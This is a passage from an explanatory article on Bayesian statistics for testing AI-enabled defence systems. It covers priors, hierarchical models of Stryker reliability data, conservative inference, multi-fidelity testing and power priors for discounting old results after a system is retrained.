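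With more testing, and 180 successes in 200 trials, the estimated success rate rises only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.896, but the probability that it exceeds 0.80 rises from 0.82 to more than 0.999. The probability of five successes in a row is now 0.581, close to the 0.578 found by raising the mean to the fifth power, because little uncertainty about the rate remains.

In *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023), Sieck and Kolsti argue that decision makers find such statements easier to use than those of classical statistics. A classical claim of "95 per cent confidence" that a system meets a requirement typically means that a system worse than the requirement would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests, as Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The Bayesian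 statement gives the probability that the system meets the requirement, given the tests it has passed. Unlike the classical claim, it needs a prior.

### The price of high reliability

A success rate above 0.80 is a modest requirement. If the army wants to be 95 per cent sure that the rate exceeds 0.99, the testers need many more trials, even if nothing ever goes wrong. Starting from a uniform prior, n successes without a failure give Beta(n + 1, 1), and the probability that p exceeds 0.99 is

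1 − 0.99^(n + 1).

This reaches 0.95 when n is 298. The testers would need only 28 trials for a required rate of 0.9 and 2,994 for 0.999, so each additional nine multiplies the number of trials by about ten. If one trial fails, they need 472 trials in total, instead of 298, to reach the same conclusion about 0.99.

The classical method requires 299 trials without failure, one more than the Bayesian method. The uniform prior gives a probability of only 1 per cent to success rates above 0.99, so it isn't neutral, even though the two methods agree closely. The 298 trials have to raise that probability to 95 per cent. Someone with good reasons to expect a reliable system would start with a higher probability and need fewer trials.

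### Sharing information between related systems

Testers more often have a few trials of each of several variants, or of one system in several places, than hundreds of trials of one system under one set of conditions. Pooling all the results ignores the differences between these groups, while analysing each group separately leaves some with almost no data. A hierarchical model is a compromise in which each group has its own success rate, but the rates come from a common distribution.

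For example, the drone's testers might find that its success rates over many roads follow a Beta(16, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 0.80. Over a new road, the drone succeeds in two trials out of four, which alone would give an estimate of 0.50. With Beta(16, 4) as the prior, the posterior is Beta(18, 6), which has a mean of 0.75. If the drone had succeeded in 50 trials out of 100 over the new road, the estimate would have been 0.55, because the new data would have outweighed the data from the other roads. A full hierarchical model also estimates the common distribution from the data, including how much the roads differ.

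In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues reanalysed 2003 tests of the Stryker, a family of eight-wheeled armoured vehicles whose variants share a chassis. The vehicles drove 192,793 miles in developmental testing and 66,749 miles in operational testing. The army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. The standard analysis divides each variant's operational test miles by its number of aborts in that test and uses no other data.

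The commander's vehicles had one abort in a combined 8,494 miles, so this method gave an estimate of 8,494 miles per abort, although no single vehicle of this type had driven more than about 2,000 miles in that test. In developmental testing, the same variant had an abort about every 2,200 miles, and its design did not change much between the two tests. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, call the 8,494-mile estimate "highly suspect".

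The hierarchical model gives each variant its own typical distance between aborts and draws these distances from a common distribution. It then multiplies every variant's distance by the same factor to account for the change from developmental to operational testing. Dickinson and colleagues estimated this factor at 0.83, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.53 to 1.26, so the vehicles probably travelled somewhat less far between aborts when soldiers used them. The model's posterior has no simple formula like the beta-binomial update, so the team approximated it with a million random draws.

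| Variant | Operational miles | Aborts | Miles per abort, operational data alone | Miles per abort, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | 1,967 | 0 | No estimate (at least 657) | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 29,982 | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
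| Engineer squad vehicle | 3,771 | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals. The model helps most where data are scarce. It gives a believable figure for the commander's vehicle and an estimate for the medical vehicle, which had no aborts and no developmental data. The estimate for the medical vehicle comes almost entirely from the other seven variants, so its interval is wide.

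The lower two rows of the table are less reassuring. The infantry carrier falls short of 1,000 miles on operational data alone but passes in the hierarchical model, even though it had the most operational data of any variant. The engineer vehicle had an abort about every 720 miles in developmental testing and every 290 miles in operational testing, a fall of 60 per cent. The model's shared factor allows a typical fall of only 17 per cent, so its estimate for this vehicle is more than double the operational figure. Real missions may have been particularly hard on the vehicle, which carries mine-clearing equipment, and a shared factor would partly hide that. Some of the difference between the two analyses is due to their using different curves for the distances between failures.

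The combined estimates are more precise. Dickinson and colleagues describe them as more accurate, but the study can't show this because nobody knows the true figures.

Other assumptions can have a similar effect. Fronczyk and colleagues also analysed an invented family of four combat vehicles over three test phases, with repairs between phases. Their model required reliability to improve after each round of repairs, and it showed improvement in all four vehicles, while the standard analysis showed improvement in only two. They acknowledge that the assumption made the results more definite and call for sensitivity analyses.

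In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) later applied several Bayesian methods to the Stryker data and measured how much each assumption affected the results. They concluded that combining information is promising but that testers must be able to justify their assumptions. Freeman and Kerr (2023) point out in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* that testers must refit the whole hierarchical model whenever new data arrive, which is a practical drawback for systems that keep changing. The alternatives they describe carry old results forward at a reduced weight.

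### Does the prior decide the answer?

Critics of Bayesian testing object that a manufacturer could choose a favourable prior to pass a system that would otherwise fail. The National Academies' *Linking Information Across the Acquisition Process* takes this objection seriously, because a company whose programme was cancelled could complain that a different prior would have saved it. It gives the example of a weapon that hits 7 targets out of 10. With a uniform prior, the estimated hit rate is 0.67. If the engineers had expected a rate of about 0.85, because the previous model's was 0.75 and they had improved it, the estimate would be 0.73.

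The National Academies text replies that every analysis involves judgement. For instance, test conditions never quite match combat, so somebody has to judge how far the results apply to it. A Bayesian analysis at least puts part of this judgement in writing, where others can challenge it. The text also recommends that someone with no stake in the outcome make the judgement. Sieck and Kolsti add that everyone involved should agree on the prior, and document it, before seeing any test data.

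These rules guard against manipulation, but honest experts can still disagree about the prior. Testers therefore repeat the calculation with different priors, which is called a sensitivity analysis. Sieck and Kolsti want at least one informative and one non-informative prior, and DOT&E asks for a similar check in its guidance. The table shows what this would look like for the drone, with a required success rate of 0.80.

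| Prior | Mean after 18 of 20 | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.80 | Mean after 180 of 200 | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 | More than 0.999 |
| Optimistic, Beta(17, 3) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | More than 0.999 |
| Sceptical, Beta(10, 10) | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

After 20 trials, the objection is justified. The optimist is 91 per cent sure that the drone meets the requirement, while the sceptic is only 7 per cent sure. After 200 trials, they agree for practical purposes. The prior therefore matters most when there are few tests, which is also when testers have the most to gain from using one.

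The prior also still matters when the required probability of success is very high, even after many tests. If the testers see no failures, the data rule out poor systems but can't distinguish a system that fails once in ten thousand missions from one that fails once in a million, so that distinction depends on the prior. A sensitivity analysis covers only the priors that the analysts try.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

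Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed a stricter method, conservative Bayesian inference, for software that protects nuclear power plants and similar systems. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", rather than drawing a complete prior curve. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

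*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works this out for a system whose required failure rate is b and whose developers aimed for a lower rate, ε. Before testing, the assessor believes with probability θ that the system's failure rate is ε or lower. If the system then completes n trials without a failure, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts all its probability on just two failure rates.

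It puts the probability θ exactly at ε. Of all the systems that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to avoid failures, so a clean record supports it least. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes just above b. A system there violates the requirement by such a small margin that tests have the greatest difficulty in exposing it. The confidence that the failure rate is no higher than b is then

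θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For the drone, let b be 0.01 and ε be 0.001. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the drone had met the goal would need 83 trials without failure to become 95 per cent sure that its success rate exceeds 0.99. An assessor who was 10 per cent sure would need 569. The uniform prior gave 298, which lies between the two.

Zhao and colleagues used the method to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had used classical statistics to get a figure of 275 million miles. The conservative method required 69 million miles given 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than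 human drivers, and 476 million given 10 per cent prior confidence.

A conservative method can therefore require less testing than a classical one, because it lets the assessor use evidence from outside the test. This advantage disappears if a fatality occurs. In a second example, with a stricter requirement and one fatality, the uniform prior required 1.15 billion miles of testing and the conservative method required 3.88 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence.

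A uniform prior can also be much too optimistic about future missions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad ask how many demands a program must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99 per cent sure that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst case within each range, the answer rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divide the ranges. Assuming the exact shape of the uniform curve, which few assessors could defend, therefore reduces the required testing by roughly nine-tenths.

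The worst prior depends on the question, so assessors can't use the same pessimistic prior for everything. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is pessimistic about the probability of meeting a requirement isn't necessarily pessimistic about the next 46 demands.

Conservative inference still requires judgement, since the difference between 69 and 476 million miles comes from a single number, θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. For self-driving cars, they place most of their hope in simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and contain no machine learning, because engineers can verify these by established methods. The drone's detector has no such backup, and new kinds of learned component have little history on which to base θ. A cautious assessor would therefore probably have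 to choose a low θ and accept a long test.

Assessors can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from incomplete logs, even when they try to use the logs conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* for logs that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The drone's testers should therefore record missed vehicles and false alarms separately.

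### Assumptions that a changing system breaks

All these calculations rest on assumptions about how the results arose. The beta-binomial update requires independent trials and a constant success rate. Its answer applies to the mission only if testers also drew the trials from the operational profile.

Test results are not independent when failures come in clusters. If fog settles over the road, the drone may miss ten vehicles in a row, while on a clear day it may miss none. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the examples of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions and a program whose internal state stays corrupted after its first failure. They use a model by the statistician J. Klotz that has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed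 by another.

A drone that fails in 10 per cent of its trials, independently, has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row. If each failure has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the overall failure rate can still be 10 per cent, but the chance of passing 20 in a row rises to 73 per cent. A clean record is much weaker evidence of reliability when failures cluster, because the trials probably just fell in a good period.

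Salako and Zhao combined this model with conservative inference and found that a long record without failures can eventually lower the assessor's confidence, and that a record with a few failures can support more confidence than a perfect one. An assessor who allows for clustering has to consider a bad system that stays in whatever state it starts in, always succeeding or always failing. An isolated failure between successes rules out such a system, while a perfect record, however long, does little to rule it out.

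Testers can reduce the problem by spreading trials over different days, roads and light conditions, but the mix of conditions must match the mission's. If the testers fly only in daylight and the drone succeeds in 190 trials out of 200, the posterior is Beta(191, 11), with a mean of 0.95. The probability that the success rate is below 0.80 is then less than one in a million. But if half the real traffic passes at dusk, when the drone misses more vehicles and succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, its true rate on the mission is 77.5 per cent. More daylight trials would make the testers more certain of the wrong answer, and a different prior would hardly help.

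A success rate that changes over time causes a similar error. Suppose the drone succeeds in 57 trials out of 60, its developers retrain it, and it then succeeds in only 12 out of 20. An analyst who combines all 80 results, starting from a uniform prior, gets a mean of 0.85 and a probability of 0.91 that the rate exceeds 0.80. The 20 trials of the current version alone give a mean of 0.59 and a probability of about 0.01. The formula ignores the order of the results, so nothing in its output shows the mistake.

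In their 2026 work on vehicle software, Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict each calculation to a fixed "operational slice" with a stable operational profile. One slice covers signalled junctions in a city, by day, in dry weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. Even within a slice, they consider independence "only approximate, at best". Because the version number is part of the definition, every update begins a new slice with no results, and an assessor who wants to use earlier results has to argue that they still apply.

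## What happens when the two methods are combined?

Wach and colleagues designed their framework to help testers argue that results from an earlier version, a cheaper prototype or a different place still apply. Its Bayesian half is a network that carries results from one test stage to the next, up to the fielded system.

The team developed the framework on Silverfish, an imaginary weapon system that stops people and vehicles from crossing a field. Tripwires, infrared sensors and a drone's camera monitor the field. Software combines their data and estimates the probability that an intruder is a combatant, and a human operator decides whether to fire. In the slides from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the field covers about 100 acres. A vehicle at the assumed top speed of 10 miles per hour crosses it in 2.3 minutes, so an alert that arrives two minutes late is almost useless.

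### From a description of the mission to a probability

Testers begin by describing the real mission and the fielded system. The Silverfish drone's mission is to watch the field, pick out possible attackers and report them to the operator. The fielded system consists of the airframe, the camera, the detector and the rest of the software.

Freeman and Wach then map each surrogate to what it stands in for. The mission and the system need separate morphisms, because a test can be close to one and far from the other. Filming cars with the final drone uses the right system on a distant mission. Running the detector alone on video of people creeping across a field would be close to the real mission but far from the full system. They suggest using the input/output frame to compare missions and the network of components to compare systems.

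Next, the testers arrange the stages in a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects them with arrows. The simplest version has three stages: the detector on prototype hardware, the detector on early production hardware, and the fielded system on its real mission. Each arrow has a conditional probability, called a link probability, such as the probability that the production drone detects a vehicle that the prototype detected.

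Finally, they calculate the probability of each outcome on the fielded system. If the surrogate's possible outcomes are numbered j, the probability of outcome i on the fielded system is

P(fielded i) = Σ P(fielded i | surrogate j) × P(surrogate j),

where the sum runs over all values of j. (Freeman and Wach print the letter i for both outcomes, but their explanation makes the intended sum clear.) The same formula can connect a simulation to the prototype. If testers can estimate the links accurately, Freeman and Wach argue, they can learn about the fielded system "by mostly running lower-fidelity tests".

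### Four outcomes and their costs

A detector can catch an attacker, miss one, raise a false alarm, or correctly raise no alarm. Freeman and Wach assign each of these four outcomes its own loss, since missing an attacker may matter far more than raising a false alarm. The values in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Target present? | Target reported? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Yes | Yes | 0 |
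| False negative | Yes | No | 100 |
| False positive | No | Yes | 5 |
| True negative | No | No | 0 |

The expected cost is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability:

E(C) = C₁P₁ + C₂P₂ + C₃P₃ + C₄P₄.

Suppose the drone reports 80 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of other objects, and that a missed target counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 5. If one passing object in ten is a target, the probability of a false negative is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the probability of a false positive is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The expected loss per object is 100 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.045, or about 2.2. A more sensitive setting that reports 90 per cent of targets, with false alarms for 20 per cent of other objects, has a slightly lower expected loss of 1.9.

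If only one object in a hundred is a target, the ranking reverses. The original setting has an expected loss of 0.45 per object, while the sensitive setting has 1.09 because nearly all its alerts are false. Testers therefore can't choose between the settings without knowing the operational profile and how serious the commander considers each kind of error.

Four outcomes at each stage give sixteen link probabilities between consecutive stages. Half of them are zero if both systems watch the same objects, because a target for one drone is also a target for the other. The testers then have four numbers to estimate. Two are the fielded system's detection rates for targets that the surrogate detected and for targets it missed. The other two are the fielded system's false-alarm rates for non-targets that the surrogate reported and for non-targets it ignored.

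### The soccer and street pilots

The team tried parts of the framework in two pilots with YOLOv3, a version of the open-source detector You Only Look Once (YOLO). YOLO's developers had tested it, but the team did not know how, so Freeman and Wach conclude that nobody could say how those tests related to the Silverfish mission.

In the soccer pilot, the researchers trained a model on stock video of a match to sort the players into two teams by the colours and patterns of their clothes. One team represented friends and the other enemies. The researchers used the original video and a blurred copy to imitate a better and a worse camera.

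The detector used in the street pilot had already been trained on a public collection of labelled photographs. Small vehicles counted as friends and large ones as enemies. The software followed each vehicle from frame to frame, estimated its speed and plotted its position on a grid.

For part of the street pilot, the team flew its two drones with different cameras. The cheaper one, a Ryze Tello, stood in for the prototype, and the better one, a Parrot ANAFI, stood in for the early production model. Tests of two such models would normally be months apart. Flying both at once works well for estimating link probabilities, because both drones film the same cars and testers can check, car by car, whether the ANAFI detected what the Tello detected.

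The researchers did not publish such a comparison. Wach and colleagues say their article focuses on "exposure to the framework rather than the data". Neither that article nor the 2023 sequel reports how many vehicles passed, how many each drone detected or how often the drones agreed. Neither contains a measured morphism or a final probability of mission success. Wach and colleagues conclude that success with the cheaper drone indicates success with the better one, but they don't estimate how strongly.

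They do acknowledge that their data set was small, and the Systems Engineering Research Center's *Incubator Report* (2022) describes the project as incubator research, so the lack of results isn't surprising. The pilots also left out the problem that motivated the framework. The detector did not keep learning, no opponent tried to fool it, and the two drones flew at the same time of day.

In a later article, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) used the same pilots and mapped where in the picture the detector made mistakes. In their example, most of the missed and incorrect detections were near the edges. A link probability averaged over the whole picture could therefore be too high for a vehicle that crosses only a corner of it.

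Any link between the drones would depend on the image-processing settings as well as on the hardware. Before the detector received a frame, the software shrank it, blurred it slightly to remove noise, and cropped it, which may have removed some of the difference between the 5-megapixel and 21-megapixel cameras.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how the calculation works. Suppose the cheap drone detects 80 per cent of vehicles. The better drone detects 95 per cent of the vehicles that the cheap one detects and 60 per cent of those it misses. Its overall detection rate is

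0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88.

The fielded system detects 90 per cent of the vehicles that the better drone detects and 30 per cent of those it misses:

0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.828.

The prediction for the fielded system is therefore 82.8 per cent. The formula is a standard rule of probability, so the prediction's accuracy depends only on the numbers put into it.

Suppose the 90 per cent comes from only ten paired trials, in which the better drone detected all ten vehicles and the fielded system detected nine. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 2), and the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.587 to 0.977. Even if all the other numbers are exactly right, the prediction could be anywhere between 0.553 and 0.896. If the army requires 80 per cent, the testers can't tell whether the system will meet the requirement. They could fly the cheap drone another thousand times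 without narrowing this range, because those flights contain no information about what the fielded system does.

The cheap drone's results have surprisingly little influence on the prediction. Combining the two equations gives

fielded rate = 0.66 + 0.21 × cheap drone's rate.

The prediction would be 66 per cent if the cheap drone detected nothing and 87 per cent if it detected everything. The factor 0.21 is the product of two differences, 0.95 − 0.60 and 0.90 − 0.30. Each difference measures how much one system's result depends on the previous system's. If the fielded system were equally likely to detect a vehicle whether or not the better drone had, the second difference would be zero and the surrogate tests would not help predict the fielded system's performance. Each extra stage multiplies the factor by another difference, usually well below 1.

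We can also calculate how much the surrogate results improve the estimate. Suppose the testers know the better drone's detection rate exactly, after thousands of flights, and run 100 trials pairing it with the fielded system. They can then estimate the fielded system's rate about as precisely as they could from 136 trials of that system alone. If they use the cheap drone instead, the 100 paired trials are equivalent to only about 105 trials of the fielded system alone.

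A closer surrogate is far more useful. If the fielded system detected 99 per cent of what the better drone detected and 5 per cent of what it missed, 100 paired trials would be worth about 750. Freeman and Wach's hope of relying mostly on cheaper tests is therefore reasonable for surrogates that succeed and fail on the same vehicles as the fielded system, but much less so for those that merely have a similar success rate.

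The links that follow a failure are the hardest to estimate, because good surrogates rarely fail. The better drone misses 12 per cent of vehicles, so the testers need about 83 paired passes to collect ten misses. They could collect misses faster by choosing difficult scenes, such as half-hidden trucks at dusk, but the estimates would be reliable only for scenes of that kind.

Links can also change with the conditions. Suppose the cheap drone's detection rate falls to 50 per cent at dusk. With the links measured in daylight, the equation predicts 76.5 per cent for the fielded system. This is correct only if the links are the same at dusk. They may differ if, for example, the fielded system's camera works poorly in low light.

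Equipment changes raise the same problem. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, describes a simulated detection system with a lens, a camera and a classifier. The researchers damaged pixels, reduced the brightness, and doubled and halved the resolution, and found that such physical changes affected the learned component's performance. They recommend calibrating the simulation against a real detection system. This result suggests that testers should measure a link again after replacing a camera, even if the detector is the same.

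### From a morphism to mission success

Freeman and Wach connect the two halves of the framework by arguing that a morphism between two systems' implementations implies a morphism at the mission level, which is therefore "indicative of mission success". This conclusion doesn't follow without further evidence.

One problem is that a morphism does not itself supply a link probability. An exact match in behaviour would set the links to 1 and 0, because the fielded system would detect exactly the vehicles that the surrogate detected. But real drones match only approximately, and the framework has no rule for turning a degree of similarity into a probability. An engineer who knows that one camera has 5 megapixels and another has 21 cannot tell from that alone whether the link between the drones is 0.95 or 0.75.

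Testers can fix this by measuring the links in paired trials and using the morphism to choose the prior. In the example, engineers who had checked that the better drone and the fielded system share a detector, an alert rule and a type of lens might expect a link of 0.9 and give this guess the weight of 20 trials. After nine successes in ten paired trials, the posterior would be Beta(27, 3), and the prediction would range from 0.72 to 0.90 instead of from 0.55 to 0.90. The improvement comes entirely from the engineers' judgement, so they would have to defend that judgement. Without it, 90 successes in 100 paired trials would narrow the range to 0.76 to 0.87.

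Another problem is that agreement at the level of the input/output frame guarantees only that two systems have the same interface. The Tello and the ANAFI had the same task, since they watched the same street at the same time, but one may have detected vehicles better than the other. Matching components would guarantee equal performance, but the drones had different cameras. To show that performance carries over from one drone to the other, testers would have to compare their detection rates over many vehicles in the mission's conditions.

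A morphism can justify applying a test result to the mission, but the result also has to be good enough to meet the requirement. If a prototype misses half the vehicles and the fielded system is equivalent to it, the fielded system will miss half of them too.

Mission success also depends on the operator, who must receive the alert in time and make the right decision. Testers can include these later stages in the network. If the operator responds correctly and in time to 90 per cent of the fielded system's detections, the drone's detection rate of 82.8 per cent gives a mission success rate of 74.5 per cent for vehicles that should be stopped.

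The hardest step is relating results from the surrogate mission to the real one. Testers can pair the results of two drones that film the same car, but there is no natural way to pair a car on a street with an attacker in a field. A probability such as "the probability of detecting an attacker, given that the prototype detected a car" has no clear meaning until somebody specifies which car and which attacker.

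Staging a more realistic mission would help. Wach and colleagues proposed having students walk across a field as the two opposing sides, which would let several drones film the same "attackers". Testers could also compare overall rates instead of individual detections. With results for many detectors on both cars and staged attackers, they could use a hierarchical model to estimate how well one rate predicts the other. They would still have to judge how closely students resemble people who are trying not to be seen.

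### Carrying priors between test phases

The same researchers continued their work in a larger programme for the Pentagon's operational test office. The programme developed the Bayesian methods much further than the systems theory. *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, 2024) summarizes the programme's approach to joining test phases as "Carry knowledge across test phases via Bayesian priors". Testers give the prior less weight if the system or its environment changes between phases.

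The programme turned this into software that testers can try without writing code. According to the 2024 report from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the team built web applications for reliability data and for pass-or-fail data, including one that handles any number of test phases. It also worked through an example with an imaginary torpedo. On the web page *Integrated Test & Evaluation*, Krometis lists articles from this work on choosing priors and combining test phases.

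Reducing the weight of a prior is simpler than estimating links because it doesn't require paired trials. But it treats old results as weaker evidence about the same success rate, when the new system's rate may be systematically different. Suppose a prototype detected 80 of 100 vehicles and the fielded system detects 19 of its first 20. If each old result counts for a fifth of a new one, the old tests add 16 successes and 4 failures. With a uniform prior, the estimate for the fielded system is 36 ÷ 42, or 86 per cent, compared with 91 per cent from its own results alone. If the testers knew that the fielded system's new camera improves detection, they could include that knowledge in a link, whereas a lower weight only reduces the influence of the old results.

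As the report describes it, this work does not use morphisms to set the weights. Another project in the same programme connected a Bayesian network to a digital test plan so that planners could calculate the value of different tests. This is close to the original idea of using a network to decide what to test, but the report doesn't describe a measured equivalence between systems as part of that project.

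### Multi-fidelity testing

Multi-fidelity testing combines cheap, crude tests with expensive, realistic ones. In their March 2024 article, Seif and colleagues cite the 2022 framework and ask developers and testers to treat all their simulations, prototypes and trials as one "body of evidence". They recommend that developers share summaries of their early tests and record how realistic each model is. They also note that researchers still need to quantify the differences between models and the effect of those differences on performance. Setting the framework's link probabilities requires both.

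By September, the group had a working method. *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Seif, Yang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it on a simulated self-driving car. The car drove through a roundabout while YOLOv8, a newer version of the detector, looked for other vehicles. The requirements included working in overhead sunlight, in rain and with a quarter of the view blocked. The researchers could reduce the computation the simulation needed by using fewer pixels or simpler weather.

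The method measures uncertainty about a requirement by its entropy. If P is the probability that the system meets the requirement, the entropy is

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

Entropy is 1 when P is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the testers become sure that the system will pass or sure that it will fail. For a single requirement, an entropy below 0.1 means the testers are about 98.7 per cent sure either way. After each test, the method updates P with Bayes' rule and chooses the next test by weighing the expected reduction in entropy against the cost.

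The 2024 report compares the cost of reaching an entropy below 0.1 with three ways of choosing tests:

| Way of choosing tests | Number of tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-fidelity method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Most realistic simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random choice | 12 | 3.07 |

The multi-fidelity method needed the most tests but cost 63 per cent less than using only the most realistic simulation. In their slides, Seif and colleagues report a saving of 41 per cent with a stricter threshold of 0.01. Unlike the results of the pilot studies with drones, these savings were measured for a complete procedure.

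However, testers using the method need to know in advance how likely each test is to represent the system's real performance. This probability plays the same role as a link probability. The demonstration took place entirely in simulation, so it could not check the probability against a real car. In a simplified calculation where testers begin with P = 0.5 and each test independently gives the correct answer with probability 0.8, four passes in a row bring the entropy below 0.1. If the probability is only 0.6, they need 11 passes.

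Independence between test runs matters just as much. If the simulator makes rain look too thin, it will do so in every run. Repeating a test then adds no evidence, and P should stay at 0.8 however often the system passes.

The requirement that the detector's average confidence in its vehicle predictions exceed 80 per cent was also a weak measure of success, because a detector can be confident in wrong predictions. Although the programme's title mentions evolving systems, the demonstration varied only the realism of the environment. Seif and colleagues left AI models that change over time for future work.

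### Work since 2025

Wach later helped build a cheap testbed for trying out testing methods. *Digital Engineering Testbed for Test and Evaluation* (Sandman, Wach and colleagues, 2025) describes Operation Safe Passage, an imaginary mission to move troops and cargo across a minefield, with a Lego robot as the vehicle and sticky notes as the mines. In mock reviews, tests showed that the robot lacked traction at low weights, which led to a design change, and that the best tyre size depended on the terrain. The testbed includes stand-ins for the mission, system, terrain and threat, so it would suit a trial of the full framework. The team still listed "mathematically underpinned models/data" among its next steps.

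Freeman also worked on deciding which tests are worth running. In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) start from the risks that testing should reduce. They ask what testers need to know about a system before they test it, and when testing is the wrong tool.

Other researchers have worked on the weak point of the original proposal, the relation between a surrogate and the real system. *AgentAssay* (2026), which covers software agents built on language models, measures the correlation between a cheap model's behaviour and an expensive one's, and uses it to decide how many trials to run on each. A correlation is easier to obtain than a morphism, but it does not guarantee similar success rates, because the two rates can rise and fall together while one is consistently lower.

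Testers can also go back to the realistic test whenever the surrogate's prediction is unclear. *SimFusion* (2026), a study of automated driving, uses such a method as a baseline. A fast surrogate predicts the result of a detailed simulation, with a margin based on its average past error. If all results within that margin would pass, or all would fail, the testers accept the prediction. Otherwise, they run the detailed simulation. For example, if a car must stay at least 2 metres from others and the margin is 1 metre, they would accept a predicted distance of 5 metres but run the simulation for a predicted 2.5 metres. Because the margin is an average error, some accepted predictions will still be wrong.

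*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) goes further by correcting the surrogate during testing. Each result from the real system shows where the surrogate was wrong, and the corrected surrogate helps choose the next scenario. According to the paper, earlier methods had not resolved the core challenge of correcting such errors during testing while keeping the tests efficient and reliable. If the system keeps learning, testers would have to continue making these corrections after every update, because the surrogate's errors might change.

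## How much do old results count after a change?

Suppose the drone succeeded in 190 of 200 staged missions before its developers retrained the detector, and the updated drone succeeds in 15 of its first 20. Repeating all 200 missions would show how good the new version is, but Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) warn in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* that retesting a system whenever its models change may be "expensive, infeasible or impractical."

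Discarding the old results leaves testers with only 20 of the 220 missions. Pooling all 220 gives 205 successes, or 93 per cent, but assumes that retraining changed nothing. That assumption is hard to believe here, because a drone with a true success rate of 95 per cent would succeed in 15 or fewer of 20 missions only about once in 400 such tests. The old record probably still has some value, though, because the two versions share an airframe, a camera and much of their training data.

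### The power prior

The power prior is a compromise between discarding and pooling. Testers raise the likelihood of the old results to a discount weight w between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the prior they held before any testing:

discounted prior ∝ (likelihood of old results)^w × initial prior.

For successes and failures, this means each old result counts as a fraction w of a new one. Starting from a uniform prior, the drone's posterior is Beta(1 + 190w + 15, 1 + 10w + 5).

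| Discount weight | Posterior | Mean success rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(206, 16) | 0.93 | More than 0.999 |
| 0.1 | Beta(35, 7) | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0 | Beta(16, 6) | 0.73 | 0.23 |

If the army requires a success rate of 0.80, the drone passes or fails depending on w, so testers need a good reason for the value they choose.

Most of the theory comes from medicine, where statisticians supplement a new trial with data from patients in earlier ones, a practice called borrowing. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, includes borrowing among its examples. Testers have more reason than medical statisticians to discount old results, because retraining changes a detector, while a treatment usually stays the same from one trial to the next.

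### The best weight for a known change

In August 2026, Reznik, in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions of new results. It scores predictions by log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the testers gave to what actually happened. For n old tests and a single unknown success rate, the best weight is approximately

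w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2nD).

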